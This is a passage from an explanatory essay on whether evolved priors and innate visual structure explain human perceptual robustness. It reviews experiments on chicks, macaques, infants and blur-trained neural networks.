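The cost function favours descriptions that use only a few patterns at a time, and λ sets the strength of this preference. This amounts to a prior that each pattern is usually absent but occasionally strong. The learned patterns were small, slanted edges at various scales, much like the stimuli that many V1 cells respond to most strongly, although the program used no labels or brain data.

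This result shows that visual experience could produce such cells, but not that it does. Natural selection could instead have produced them over many generations, with the genome encoding how to build them. Both processes would fit the filters to the same images and so produce similar filters, which means that the match between filters and images doesn't show which process was responsible. Similar filters also appear in artificial networks trained on photographs, which suggests that a machine may not need to inherit this bias.

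### What a good prior costs

Priors that improve perception on average also cause illusions. The faint pattern in the table had a noise variance of 16. If speeds really follow the prior, pulling the estimate towards zero reduces the average squared error from 16 to about 11. But the benefit depends on the true speed v, for which the average squared error is

0.69² × 16 + 0.31² × v²

The first term is the remaining noise, and the second is the error that the prior introduces. Their total stays below the raw measurement's error of 16 for speeds up to 9.4 degrees per second, a range that includes about 88% of movements under this prior. At 20 degrees per second the total is about 46, nearly three times the raw error.

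The effect of a prior under distribution shift depends on whether the evidence or the world has changed. A good prior helps more than before when fog or blur makes the evidence worse but the world stays the same. If the world changes so that fast motion or light from below becomes common, the same prior makes perception worse, especially when the evidence is poor. Evolved priors are therefore a plausible source of robustness to noise, but a much less plausible source of robustness to surroundings unlike those of our ancestors.

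Faces show the cost in ordinary life. *Lighting faces* reports that people recognise familiar faces less accurately when the light comes from below. Priors can also overrule one another. Most people who look at a hollow mask lit from above see a normal, bulging face lit from below. Suppose the prior for overhead light is 0.7 and the prior for a bulging face is 0.99. If the two are independent and the image fits both scenes equally well, the comparison is

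bulging, lit from below: 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.297

hollow, lit from above: 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007

The wrong answer wins by about 42 to 1. For anyone who isn't shopping for masks, this is a sensible way to see faces.

### Can a prior explain anything at all?

Critics of Bayesian models object that a researcher can always find some prior that fits the results. Some experiments, for example, have found that faint patterns seem to move faster, not slower, at high speeds. Stocker and Simoncelli found no such effect, but they concede that their model could have accommodated it with a prior that rises at high speeds. A prior that is inferred from a person's errors and then used to explain the same errors does little more than describe them.

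The model is easier to refute when a single prior has to account for errors at several noise levels. Suppose someone underestimates the speed of a high-contrast pattern by 0.5 degrees per second. Some slope of the prior will fit that error, whatever its size. But if a lower-contrast pattern doubles the standard deviation of the noise, the variance quadruples, so the same slope implies an error of 2 degrees per second. An error of 1 would count against the model. The test assumes that contrast changes the amount of noise, a question reopened by *Does contrast modulate estimation noise in visual speed perception?* (Yu, Kemp and Domini, 2026).

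It's better still to measure the prior independently of the person's behaviour, as the edge counts do for orientation. Even then, the theory can be adjusted to fit the results. Other experiments have found errors away from horizontal and vertical, and explaining them requires an extra assumption about how efficient coding makes the noise lopsided. A prior for speed is difficult to measure independently because the motion reaching the eye depends on how the eyes, head and body move. For light, Stone points out that an estimated prior may apply only to the kind of picture tested, which could explain why pictures and symbols gave different values.

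The orientation prior has good support, the slow-motion prior has reasonable support, and the light prior is real but hard to quantify. None of the experiments proves that the brain applies Bayes' rule.

### Which assumptions could a machine borrow?

The assumption that light comes from above suits life under a sky. It would cause errors for a camera on an endoscope, which carries its own lamp, or on a submarine with lights mounted low on the hull. The preference for horizontal and vertical edges depends on gravity, on upright plants and buildings, and on an observer who usually holds its head level, so it doesn't suit microscope slides, which have no right way up. In such cases, engineers can borrow the method and measure how common each direction of light or edge is in the machine's own surroundings, but they have no reason to copy the values measured for humans.

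Other assumptions follow from how solid objects behave. Weiss and Adelson, in *Slow and Smooth*, use a prior that favours slow and smooth motion, where smooth means that neighbouring points move in similar ways. What counts as slow depends on the observer, because the scene moves much faster past a racing drone than past a seated person. Smoothness is more general, because the parts of a solid object have to move together wherever it is. Smoothness fails at the boundary between two objects, and the failure helps locate the boundary. An object also usually keeps its shape when the light or the viewpoint changes. *Mom's shadow* reports that newly hatched chicks can recognise a solid shape from moving dots alone, an ability they share with mammals and may have inherited from a common ancestor.

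These physical assumptions are the better candidates for transfer, since they should hold for any system that looks at solid objects. They are also closer to what people do well. A tendency to represent stable shape might explain why someone recognises a silhouette of a cat, which a prior for overhead light can't. But regularities that hold everywhere also appear in almost any video, so they are the ones a machine has the best chance of learning without help. Building them in would help most where the machine has too little experience to learn them, or where its training data, such as single photographs, never show the same object from two sides.

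## What is in place before visual experience

Because evolution and experience can both fit a prior to natural scenes, biologists have to control or remove experience to test premise 3, that evolution built in part of the advantage of biological perception. They do this in four main ways, each with its own weakness:

| Method | Evidence that a trait is innate | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Testing newborns | The trait appears before vision could have taught it | Some innate traits appear late, and a few weeks of vision is already a lot of experience |
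| Controlled rearing | The trait develops although the animal has seen only what the experimenter chose | The permitted experience may have taught it |
| Deprivation | The trait develops without the one kind of experience that might teach it | If the trait is missing, the animal may have needed the experience only to keep it |
| Studying people blind from birth | The trait develops in the visual brain without sight | Touch and hearing may have supplied the information |

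Nobody can ethically raise a human baby in a controlled visual world. Young monkeys and rats need a caregiver, and watching the caregiver move gives them experience of how an object's appearance changes.

### A world with one object in it

Chicks can walk on their first day and don't need a parent. They also imprint, which means they become attached to an object they see soon after hatching and try to stay near it. An experimenter can therefore test whether a chick recognises an object, without any training, by offering it a choice of two objects and seeing which one it approaches.

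Wood (2013), in *Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations*, raised chicks in chambers where the only object was a virtual one on a screen. For a week they saw it turn back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week they chose between that object, shown from 12 ranges of viewpoint, and an unfamiliar one. Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021), in *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, report scores of 79% for the familiar range and 69% for the 11 new ones, where chance is 50%. The task is hard because turning one of these objects can change the image more than swapping it for the other object (*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, 2023).

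Wood and Wood (2015), in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, restricted the chicks' visual experience even further. Ten chicks hatched in darkness and then spent a week with only three images of one object, taken 15 degrees apart and alternating once a second. The experimenters tended them in the dark with night-vision goggles and fed them grain, because loose grain doesn't hold a fixed shape. In the second week, each chick had 189 trials covering 27 ranges of viewpoint. The unfamiliar object always appeared from the front, which made its image resemble those the chick had seen in the first week.

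The chicks spent more time with their own object on 59% of trials. Six of the ten did better than chance, or five if we leave out the familiar view. All ten stayed near the object during most rest periods, which shows that they had imprinted on it. The chicks that did no better than chance were therefore attached to the object but failed to recognise it reliably from other angles.

Simple image matching can't account for the chicks' successes. Across 54 combinations of object and viewpoint, the chicks as a group preferred the right object in 35. A program that compared pixels was right in 11, and one that compared responses of simulated V1 cells was right in 15. Both did worse than guessing because the wrong object usually looked more like the training images. The chicks still chose the imprinted object when it appeared from its familiar view, so they weren't simply going to whatever looked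 newest, a strategy that could also have scored well.

Wood concluded that robust machinery for recognising objects is an inherent feature of the newborn brain. The results support a slightly weaker claim, because every chick had a week to study its object and could also see the walls and screens change in appearance as it walked. Before that week, the chicks probably already had a tendency to generalise correctly from a few views of an object to others. This tendency is an inductive bias in the strict sense, and it is close to the assumption that solid objects keep their shape.

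A newborn chick's visual system also needs suitable experience. Chicks that saw a display jump between three images did worse than those that saw smooth rotation through a wider range of views, although the experiment can't separate the effect of smoothness from that of the extra views. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* describes 23 chicks, some raised with a realistic object and others with a moving line drawing of it. It concludes that seeing only outlines isn't enough for object recognition to develop.

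The strongest evidence that a bias is innate would be that it persists when an animal's experience contradicts it. Chicks a few days old will search for an object behind the screen that hides it. The forum post *Woods' new preprint on object permanence* discusses a preprint by Wood, Ullman and colleagues, which reports that this expectation of object permanence is "robust against opposing evidence". If other laboratories confirm the result, it would resemble Hershberger's claim that chickens lit from below still assume light comes from above, but would rest on modern, automated measurement.

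The chick results show that a small brain can inherit a useful bias about objects, but not that human babies inherit the same one. Wood and Wood argue that birds and mammals process vision with similar circuits, although these are arranged in clusters in birds and in layers in mammals.

### Practice before the eyes open

Before a developing mammal has any visual experience, cells in its retina fire spontaneously, and the activity spreads across the retina in ripples called retinal waves. Only nearby cells fire at almost the same moment, so the timing carries information about which cells are neighbours. If the brain strengthens connections between cells that are active together, it can use this timing to build an orderly map of the retina.

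The waves act on a map that is already roughly in place. In *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, Arcaro and Livingstone (2024) describe genes first setting up chemical gradients that guide nerve fibres to roughly the right places, and spontaneous activity then refining the result.

Experiments on mice have separated these two steps. In 2003, McLaughlin and colleagues described mice that lacked part of a receptor that the early waves depend on. Fibres from a small patch of retina normally end in a small patch of the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the midbrain. In the altered mice, they spread over a much larger area, but the map kept its overall order, presumably because the chemical gradients were intact.

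The pattern of the waves matters as well as their presence. In 2012 Zhang and colleagues made retinal cells in newborn mice sensitive to light, then used light to activate them. When they stimulated both eyes at the same time, the connections from the two eyes didn't separate properly in the brain. Stimulating the eyes at different times didn't have this effect. This is probably because cells in the same eye normally fire together more often than cells in different eyes, and simultaneous stimulation removes that difference.

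This gets detail through the genomic bottleneck efficiently, because the genome only has to specify cells that produce waves and a rule for learning from them. The resulting map is innate, even though the brain forms it by a process very like learning. Engineers can do the same by training a network on simulated waves before training it on photographs.

### Maps in two newborn monkeys

Arcaro and Livingstone (2017), in *A hierarchical, retinotopic proto-organization of the primate visual system at birth*, scanned two macaques aged 10 and 18 days to find out how much of the visual system has this kind of order at the start of life. They used functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in the blood. Pictures produced hardly any measurable response at this age, so the researchers recorded about 50 minutes of activity per monkey while the animals slept or sat quietly in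 the dark, and looked at which parts of the brain became active together.

The researchers located 16 visual areas by mapping the same monkeys again after 18 months of age, when the animals could keep their eyes still while patterns moved across a screen. In the infant recordings, activity in each area was most similar to activity in the same area on the other side of the brain, less similar to that in neighbouring areas, and least similar to that in distant ones. Comparing opposite sides of the brain matters because a scanner blurs adjacent tissue together, which could create a false resemblance between neighbouring areas.

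They also checked for maps within the areas. They divided V1 into eight bands, from the centre of gaze out to 10 degrees, and matched every other location in the visual cortex to the band whose activity it followed most closely. The resulting infant maps differed from the later, directly measured ones by 2.2 degrees on average. The same indirect method had an error of 1.4 degrees when the monkeys were about three years old, so much of the infant error probably comes from the method.

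The title includes the phrase "at birth", but the monkeys had already been seeing for 10 and 18 days. Arcaro and Livingstone answer that nerve fibres grow by only 0.4 to 1.4 millimetres a day, so the wiring that supports the maps must have begun to form in the womb. This argument is convincing for the large-scale layout but less so for its finer details. Two animals is also a small sample, though the 2024 review cites similar findings in human newborns. Ellis, Yates and colleagues (2025), in *Movies reveal the fine-grained organization of infant visual cortex*, recovered visual maps, with some imprecision, from children watching films. The youngest child was nearly five months old, too old to settle what was present at birth.

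An inherited map is an inductive bias. It connects cells that handle neighbouring parts of the scene, and it passes their signals through a series of areas, each combining information from a larger region than the last. A convolutional network has both features by design, though it also uses identical filters everywhere, which the brain doesn't. The map is in place before vision matures. *Development of visual cortical function in infant macaques* notes that young macaques are less sensitive than adults to fine detail, contrast and motion, and that their visual behaviour stays immature for months or even years.

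### Faces, with and without experience

Besides maps, evolution may also build in something about the content of scenes, and faces have been the main test of this. Adult monkeys and people have areas in the ventral visual stream that respond more to faces than to other objects, and these areas are in much the same places in every normal adult of a given species. This regularity suggests, but does not prove, that the genome specifies them.

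There is good evidence for some innate interest in faces. Newborn babies, and chicks that have never seen a face, are drawn to three dark blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth or beak. Researchers have recorded neurons in such chicks that respond more to this arrangement than to other arrangements or to the blobs alone. Sugita reported in 2008 that Japanese macaques raised for months without seeing a face still preferred faces to other things. According to *Face processing in animal models*, they liked human and monkey faces equally at first, and their preference narrowed to whichever kind they then saw.

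The brain's face areas, however, appear to need experience of faces to develop. In an experiment published in 2017, Arcaro, Livingstone and colleagues raised macaques for a year without letting them see a face. The human caregivers wore masks but left their hands and bodies visible, and room dividers hid the other monkeys, which the infants could still hear and smell. According to Arcaro and Livingstone's 2024 review, scans then showed areas for hands, bodies and scenes in the usual places, but no face areas. When the monkeys later saw faces, their face areas never became as strong as those of other monkeys.

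The deprived monkeys probably never formed face areas, rather than forming them and then losing them for lack of faces to look at. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* follows four macaques that lived with their mothers and so saw plenty of faces. Even in animals like these, fMRI with static pictures doesn't detect the face areas until about 200 days of age. Some doubt remains because fMRI can miss small groups of cells, and other researchers have found individual face-selective neurons in macaques less than six weeks old.

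The two deprivation experiments had different behavioural results, though. Sugita's monkeys preferred faces, but those in the 2017 experiment looked mainly at hands, while normally raised monkeys looked at faces. Species may explain the difference, since the later monkeys were rhesus macaques. What the monkeys could choose to look at may also matter. Hands had fed and held the later monkeys for a year, so a strong learned preference for hands could easily have outweighed a weak inherited one for faces. The review of animal models reports that rhesus infants raised without faces show a coarse sensitivity to them at three weeks, which fits this explanation.

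Ratan Murty and colleagues (2020) scanned the brains of people blind from birth while they handled 3D-printed faces and other objects. Part of the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, responded selectively to the faces, in about the same place as the face area in sighted people. A face-selective response can therefore develop there in someone who has never seen a face.

This contradicts the monkey result less directly than it seems to, because a blind adult has spent decades around people, touching faces and hearing voices, whereas the monkeys had no way of learning what a face was like. Both results are compatible with the idea that some experience of faces is necessary but need not be visual, and neither requires an inherited template of what a face looks like.

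### How a map could turn into a face area

If there is no template, something else has to explain why face areas appear in the same place in each member of a species. Arcaro and Livingstone's answer starts from the map:

1. Cells that serve the centre of gaze cover small regions, so they respond best to fine detail and to short or curved contours. Cells that serve the edges of the visual field cover larger regions and prefer long, straight ones.
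2. Faces are full of curves, and monkeys and people look straight at them. Images of faces therefore keep landing on the part of the map that already suits them. Rooms and landscapes, with their long straight edges, extend into the periphery.
3. With repeated exposure, cells that began by responding to anything round come to respond more to faces and less to other round things, such as clocks.

In the two newborn monkeys, the region that would become a face area was already most strongly linked to the centre of gaze, months before it responded selectively to faces. The evidence for an early preference for curves is weaker. Arcaro and Livingstone tested for it in one monkey at 186 days, around the age when face areas emerge, so the preference could partly result from experience.

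The account correctly predicts that areas will form for things no ancestor saw, as long as the individual looks at them enough. Young monkeys that learned to tell human symbols apart developed symbol areas in consistent places. People who can read have an area for text, and people who played a lot of Pokémon as children have one that responds to its characters. Evolution can't have prepared the brain for Pokémon, so an area's consistent location is weak evidence of an inherited template.

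Artificial networks also provide some support. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed every image containing a face from AlexNet's training data. The trained network still had units that responded selectively to faces, though they were less specialised than usual, and it could sort and distinguish faces without a significant deficit. Features learned from other objects were evidently sufficient for much of face processing. However, scans of the face-deprived monkeys showed no face areas, so the network is a poor model of how those areas form.

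The map account does not easily explain the findings in blind participants, who have no centre of gaze to point at a face. Ratan Murty and colleagues suggest that long-range connections to other parts of the brain determine where the face area develops. But visual maps seem to survive in people blind from birth, so both explanations could be partly right, with inherited connections bringing in social or tactile information and the map bringing in curved shapes. Either way, the inherited part would be wiring that makes a region suitable for faces.

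An innate attraction to three dark blobs could be part of the same process. It would take few bits to specify and would make a baby look at faces often enough to learn the rest. Evolution would then have influenced what the baby learns by directing its gaze.

### What two-month-olds can tell us

Until recently there was little evidence about how the brains of very young babies represent objects, because it is hard to keep babies still in a scanner. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) obtained usable scans from 101 awake babies at about two months and 44 at about nine months, and compared them with scans from 17 adults. The babies saw 36 pictures from 12 categories, including cats, trees, shopping carts and rubber ducks. Each picture grew larger on the screen to hold their attention.

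For each pair of pictures, the researchers measured how similar the two patterns of brain activity were. The result is a table of similarities, in which two cats might produce similar patterns and a cat and a fence quite different ones. They then correlated the babies' average table with the adults':

| Region | Two months | Nine months |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Ventral visual cortex | 0.58 | 0.65 |
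| Lateral object areas | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The ventral region is the high-level part of the ventral visual stream. In two-month-old babies, its responses already grouped pictures by category, and to some extent by whether they showed animals, even after controlling for size, colour, elongation and compactness. The distinction between animals and other things then became much sharper, with the correlation rising from 0.20 at two months to 0.55 at nine. Babies' looking behaviour doesn't show this distinction until about ten months.

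The lateral object areas, on the side of the brain, respond to intact objects in adults. They lagged far behind the ventral region, although they come earlier in the chain of processing. Their signal was about as clean as that of the early visual areas, so O'Doherty and colleagues attribute the weak result to immaturity rather than noise. Categories therefore seem to emerge while some earlier stages are still immature.

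These are averages over many babies, and the responses of any two babies were only very slightly alike. The ventral averages were more reliable at nine months (0.88 on a scale up to 1) than at two months (0.74), so some of the modest rise from 0.58 to 0.65 may reflect better measurement rather than development.

These results don't show that the categories are innate. A brain with a good learning rule could learn a great deal from two months of looking, even through eyes that see little detail or colour. Comparing babies at the same stage of growth but with different amounts of visual experience could help distinguish learning from maturation. The initial group of 130 two-month-olds included 29 born early, and the researchers counted age from the due date. A baby born eight weeks early and scanned two months after its due date has therefore had nearly four months of visual experience. If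 the categories depend on that experience, such babies should be ahead of full-term babies, although the medical effects of early birth would complicate the comparison. O'Doherty and colleagues confirmed their results in the full-term babies alone but have left comparing the two groups for later work.

O'Doherty and colleagues also compared the babies' brains with AlexNet. A trained version matched the babies better than an untrained one with the same architecture, whether or not its training had used labels. They conclude that a system can learn the features found in the infant brain from the statistics of images. As with edge-detecting cells, the match doesn't show whether babies learned these features or inherited them. The researchers leave this open, and suggest that babies may combine an innate responsiveness to categories with enough flexibility to learn their own surroundings.

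Yan, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains*, found a slower timetable. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 45 infants aged 3 to 15 months, some at more than one age. The infants saw about four grey pictures a second, showing faces, limbs, corridors, written characters or cars, and every fifth picture came from a chosen category. A brain that distinguishes that category should produce an extra signal at the rate the category appears. The researchers found no reliable signal for faces at three to four months but found one at four to six months. Signals for limbs and corridors appeared at six to eight months.

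This order matches what infants see. In head-camera recordings, faces make up about a quarter of what infants see in their first three months, and hands less than a tenth. Yan and colleagues suggest from their results that category representations are learned, including those that may have an innate basis.

The two timetables may be compatible. Electrodes on the scalp pick up lateral areas well, and O'Doherty and colleagues suggest that the slow development of those areas explains why electrical recordings find categories so late. The tests also differed in how long they showed each picture, three seconds in one and less than a quarter of a second in the other, and O'Doherty and colleagues deliberately left out faces, the category that Yan and colleagues detected first. A fair comparison would show babies the same pictures at the same speed with both recording methods.

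### How much of this is innate?

The best-supported innate feature of primate vision is its layout. The visual system has a series of areas, each containing a map of the visual field, and they are connected in roughly the adult order before the animal has had much chance to learn. Experiments on mice show how chemical gradients and spontaneous activity can produce such maps. There is also good support for an early attraction to face-like patterns, which appears in newborn humans and in chicks and monkeys raised without seeing faces. In chicks, there is a strong case for an innate bias that helps them recognise a solid object from new angles after seeing very little of it.

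The case for inherited face areas is much weaker, at least in monkeys, and the categories in two-month-old babies could be innate, learned or both. It is also unclear how much any of this contributes to robustness. The chick experiments tested a change of viewpoint, which is a real distribution shift, but not blur, noise or conflicting cues. The monkey and infant scans measured how the brain is organised, not how well it copes when the image changes. Premise 3 therefore has direct support for one kind of robustness in one species of bird. For people, it depends on the plausible but untested assumption that an inherited layout improves generalisation.

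## Whether lifetime experience explains the advantage

People can recognise a blurred dog or a car in heavy rain, and one simple explanation is that they have seen many dogs and cars in such conditions. Premise 3 is that biological perception owes part of its advantage to evolution. If lifetime experience accounts for all of the advantage, premise 3 is false, and engineers who want robust machines should change the training data instead of looking for inherited biases.

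In *Ecological Vision Hypothesis* (2026), Frank Tong and Hojin Jang propose that human vision becomes robust by learning from frequent encounters with difficult viewing conditions. If so, networks trained under similar conditions should become more robust and more like people. Blur is especially important to the hypothesis because it removes fine texture but leaves the overall shape, so a learner that often sees blurred objects has a reason to rely on shape.

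### Training on blur

Everyday vision contains more blur than most people notice. Only the centre of gaze has high resolution. The eye's lens takes a moment to refocus when someone looks from a near object to a far one, and anything much nearer or farther than the point of focus is blurred. The photographs in ImageNet, by contrast, are mostly sharp.

To test whether this matters, Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained three versions of each of eight convolutional networks. One version was trained only on sharp pictures. A "weak-blur" version was trained with roughly the amount of blur that people meet when they shift their gaze, estimated from eye-tracking recordings of people ordering coffee, making a sandwich and walking around. About 69% of its pictures were sharp, and most of the others were only slightly blurred. A "strong-blur"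 version was trained with five levels of blur in equal proportions, from none to severe, to roughly imitate how resolution falls away from the centre of gaze.

The researchers then tested the networks on 19 kinds of distortion from an extended version of ImageNet-C. Blur training significantly improved accuracy on 14 of them. The strong-blur networks were much more accurate on images with several kinds of pixel noise, although their training had included none. In the 2018 comparison of people and networks, training on one distortion had hardly helped with others, so blur seems to be unusually useful for training. Strong blur also raised the networks' shape bias to over 60%, still well below the human figure.

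Blur training had clear limits, though. Strong blur didn't help with fog, frost, snow or low contrast, all of which people also have some practice with. Under one very faint adversarial attack, the strong-blur networks were right 19.6% of the time, compared with 13.6% for the ordinary ones. The weak-blur networks, whose training came closest to measured human experience, gained much less than the strong-blur networks in most tests, so the hypothesis depends partly on whether strong blur is a fair model of peripheral vision. In an exploratory test, blurring only the outer parts of AlexNet's training pictures, which is more realistic, also improved its robustness and shape bias.

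Training on blurred images has a less certain effect on shape recognition than on robustness. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* (2023) found that a mixture of sharp and blurred training images made networks respond to blur much as people do, but improved their recognition of global shape only slightly or not at all. The networks also did not combine coarse and fine detail the way the human visual cortex does.

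A more recent experiment raises a problem for the "ecological" part of the hypothesis. Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026), in *Better Models Through Worse Images*, showed people pictures that began as extreme blur or noise and gradually became clearer, and recorded the point at which they recognised the object. They then measured the same thresholds in AlexNet and VGG-19 after different kinds of training. Blur gave the broadest improvement, and training on noise brought the networks' thresholds closest to people's. Simulated snow, fog and rain helped noticeably less. Almost nobody grows up seeing random pixel noise, so familiarity can't be the reason noise worked better than weather. Parde and colleagues attribute the difference to the severity of the distortion, because mild noise was about as ineffective as the weather.

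These experiments show that training on degraded images can make a network more robust, but they can't show that people became robust in the same way. They also separate experience from evolution less clearly than they seem to. Much of the blur in a child's visual experience comes from the inherited structure of the eye, which has only one small region of sharp vision, so every child sees blurred images for years. As with retinal waves, evolution could provide a useful bias by supplying the training data, and engineers could copy that bias by blurring some of their training images.

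### Are people ever outside their training data?

A related objection is that people seem to generalise robustly only because nobody tests them on anything truly unfamiliar. If evolution and learning are both blind fitting processes, then together they have sampled the visual world densely. A person who recognises a cup in dim light may only be interpolating between the many cups and kinds of dim light that they or their ancestors have already seen.

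Hernandez-Garcia (2020), in *Rethinking supervised learning*, supports this view with cases in which human vision does badly. People are much worse at recognising faces upside down, although turning a picture over changes none of its details. They also struggle with objects seen from unfamiliar angles, but with enough practice they can learn to recognise "Greebles", a family of invented objects, from new viewpoints. These findings suggest that people generalise well where they have relevant experience and less well elsewhere. Like Zador, Hernandez-Garcia counts our ancestors' experience as part of our training.

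This is a good reason to be careful with premise 2, because a test can then be a large distribution shift for a network and a small one for a person. It is a much weaker objection to premise 3, because it counts against that premise only if the relevant exposure happened during a person's own life. If the exposure happened to our ancestors, what we inherit from it is exactly what the argument from evolution calls a built-in bias.

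The objection could also become impossible to refute if researchers decide after the fact that anything a person can recognise must have been familiar. To avoid this, they need to use distortions that neither people nor their ancestors are likely to have met, and to test people who have had less time to practise.

### What a five-year-old has seen

Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. They reasoned that if robustness comes from accumulated experience, it should be low in young children and rise with age. Some participants saw pictures with salt-and-pepper noise on up to 35% of the pixels. Others saw pictures with eidolon distortions, which scramble local detail to increasing degrees. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, and the participant then pointed to one of 16 icons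 on a printed sheet. The researchers turned the test into a game to keep the children interested.

The youngest group, aged four to six, still did better on distorted pictures than networks trained on ImageNet. These children were less accurate than adults even on undistorted pictures, mainly because they didn't know some of the categories well. For example, they recognised only 36% of undistorted clocks, compared with 97% for adults. Relative to their own accuracy on undistorted pictures, they lost about as much as adults did with added noise, and only slightly more than adults did with eidolon distortions.

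The children also seemed to recognise objects in much the same way as adults. Shape bias was already 88% in the youngest group, although they answered using icons that may favour shape. On noisy pictures, error consistency averaged 0.36 between people of different age groups and 0.13 between people and networks.

Huber and colleagues then estimated how many images the children had seen in their lives. They counted fixations, the short periods when the eyes rest on one spot, of which the youngest group makes about 2.6 per second. But two fixations on the same wall hardly count as two different pictures, so they also tried three less generous rules. As a rough illustration, a child who has been awake for 12 hours a day for five years has had about 79 million waking seconds, which gives these totals:

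| If a new image counts... | Images by age five |
|---|---|
| at every fixation | 200 million |
| every second | 79 million |
| every eight seconds | 10 million |
| every minute | 1.3 million |

SWAG, the most robust network in the comparison, trained on 3.6 billion images twice, for a total of 7.2 billion. It was about as accurate on distorted images as the 13- to 15-year-olds, who had made about 779 million fixations. Even if every fixation counts as an image, which gives people the highest total, the network needed roughly ten times as many images.

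Some comparisons favour the children less clearly. BiT-M, a network trained on 14 million different pictures, was about as robust as a six- or seven-year-old and, under one of the moderate counting rules, had seen about as many images. That count excludes the network's repeated viewings of the same pictures. Children may also revisit what they have seen, since Huber and colleagues suggest that dreaming and imagination could generate extra training data from old memories. The data also differ in quality, because a child sees objects move and turn, can pick them up, and chooses where to look.

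The results also depend on how robustness is measured. Suppose a child's accuracy falls from 70% to 49% with noise and an adult's falls from 95% to 66.5%. Both keep 70% of their original accuracy, but the adult still recognises many more of the noisy pictures. Huber and colleagues point out that a relative measure can make a poor observer look robust, since someone who guesses at random would lose no accuracy. Absolute accuracy rose with age, mostly between the youngest group and the seven- to nine-year-olds. *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* (2024) cites earlier studies in which recognition amid clutter, noise or odd lighting did not reach adult levels until at least the age of ten.

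These findings are strong evidence against a simple version of the experience hypothesis, in which people have to practise on each distortion separately, because four-year-olds have had little opportunity to practise on salt-and-pepper noise. But experience with blur could produce the same result. In the blur experiments, networks trained only on blur became more robust to noise. A four-year-old has had tens of millions of waking seconds with blurry peripheral vision, which may be enough. The children's results therefore show that human vision needs less data than the networks did, but not whether this is due to an inherited bias or better data.

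### Chicks and machines in the same room

A more direct method is to give an animal and a machine the same experience and compare what they learn. Researchers can do this with newly hatched chicks by building a virtual copy of the chamber where a chick was raised, including the single object shown rotating on its walls. Two such experiments seem to give opposite results.

In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) raised 312 simulated agents in copies of the chambers. Each agent had a simple body, a camera and a small convolutional network, and learned by reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its actions to earn more reward. The agents received no food or labels. Their only reward came from a curiosity program, which gave more reward for views that were new or hard to predict.

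After training, 87% of the chicks could recognise their object from new angles, compared with 5% of the agents. Another 21% of the agents went to the wrong object, usually because it looked more like the images they had seen during training. The agents also differed greatly from one another despite having the same design and surroundings, while most of the chicks behaved alike.

The other experiment, *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, gave a vision transformer 80,000 images recorded by an agent moving around the virtual chamber. The transformer had no body and no labels. It learned by giving similar internal descriptions to images that were close together in time, minimising

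loss = −log [ (e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₂/τ)) / Σₖ e^(sₖ/τ) ]

Here s₁ and s₂ measure how similar the description of one image is to those of the next two, which together cover about 300 milliseconds. The sum runs over all the other images in the batch, and τ is a constant. The loss is small when an image's description is more similar to those of the next two images than to those of the others. Because the object turns smoothly, minimising the loss tends to give different views of it similar descriptions.

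The researchers then froze the transformers and trained a simple classifier to tell the two objects apart using the transformers' descriptions of them. When the classifier was trained on labelled examples from 11 viewpoint ranges and tested on the twelfth, the transformers matched or outperformed the chicks, although the smallest did worse than the larger ones. They were still about level with the chicks when the classifier was trained on one range and tested on the other 11. Convolutional networks trained with the same objective did 7.3% better than the transformers.

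The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The transformer experiment tested whether the information needed to recognise the object was present in the network. A separate classifier extracted it using labelled pictures of both objects, which no chick had. A version without labels also did better than chance, but that is a much lower standard than matching the chicks. The agents had to extract the information themselves and act on it by moving towards the right object.

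The agents' motivation may also have hurt their performance. A chick seeks out the object it knows, whereas a curiosity reward gives an agent a reason to approach a moving object instead of a blank wall, but little reason to prefer a familiar object to a new one. An agent could therefore see well and still fail the test. Pak and colleagues likewise suspect that the problem arises after vision, in processes such as memory and decision-making, because similar visual networks had learned suitable features in the same surroundings.

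Together, the experiments suggest that a chick's first week contains enough information for a fairly general learner to recognise an object from new angles. The number of images doesn't make the comparison between chick and transformer obviously unfair. If a chick's brain learns from ten images a second and the chick sleeps half the time, it sees about three million images in a week. The transformer had only 80,000 different images but went through them 100 times, for a total of eight million views.

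This weakens the case that chicks inherit a bias specifically about solid objects. They would still need some inherited bias, because the transformer's objective contains one, the assumption that things seen within a third of a second of each other belong together. That assumption takes very few bits to specify, so it could easily pass through the genomic bottleneck. The chick also needs an inherited tendency to become attached to what it has seen, or its visual knowledge would not affect where it goes. However, the transformer experiment covered only chambers with a smoothly turning object. A more specific bias might still be necessary in the harder case, where chicks saw three alternating still images.

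### Learning from a child's camera

For children, the closest equivalent is to put a camera on a child's head and train a network on the recordings. Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake did this in 2024 with networks they described as "without strong inductive biases". They wanted to find out how much a general learner could get from a child's view of the world.

The evidence from such recordings is mixed. Huber and colleagues cite one study in which networks formed powerful visual representations from them, and another that estimated networks would need millions of years of natural visual experience to recognise objects as well as people do. Learning methods that work well on ImageNet usually do much worse on video from a child's viewpoint, perhaps because the camera shakes, objects block one another and a child spends most days in the same few rooms.

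*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with a different learner. It was trained on 868 hours of video, or roughly three months of waking life, from 34 children aged about five months to five years. The network is given one full frame and only 10% of a second frame, taken less than half a second later, and must fill in the rest. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the few visible patches of the second are useful mainly for working out what has moved.

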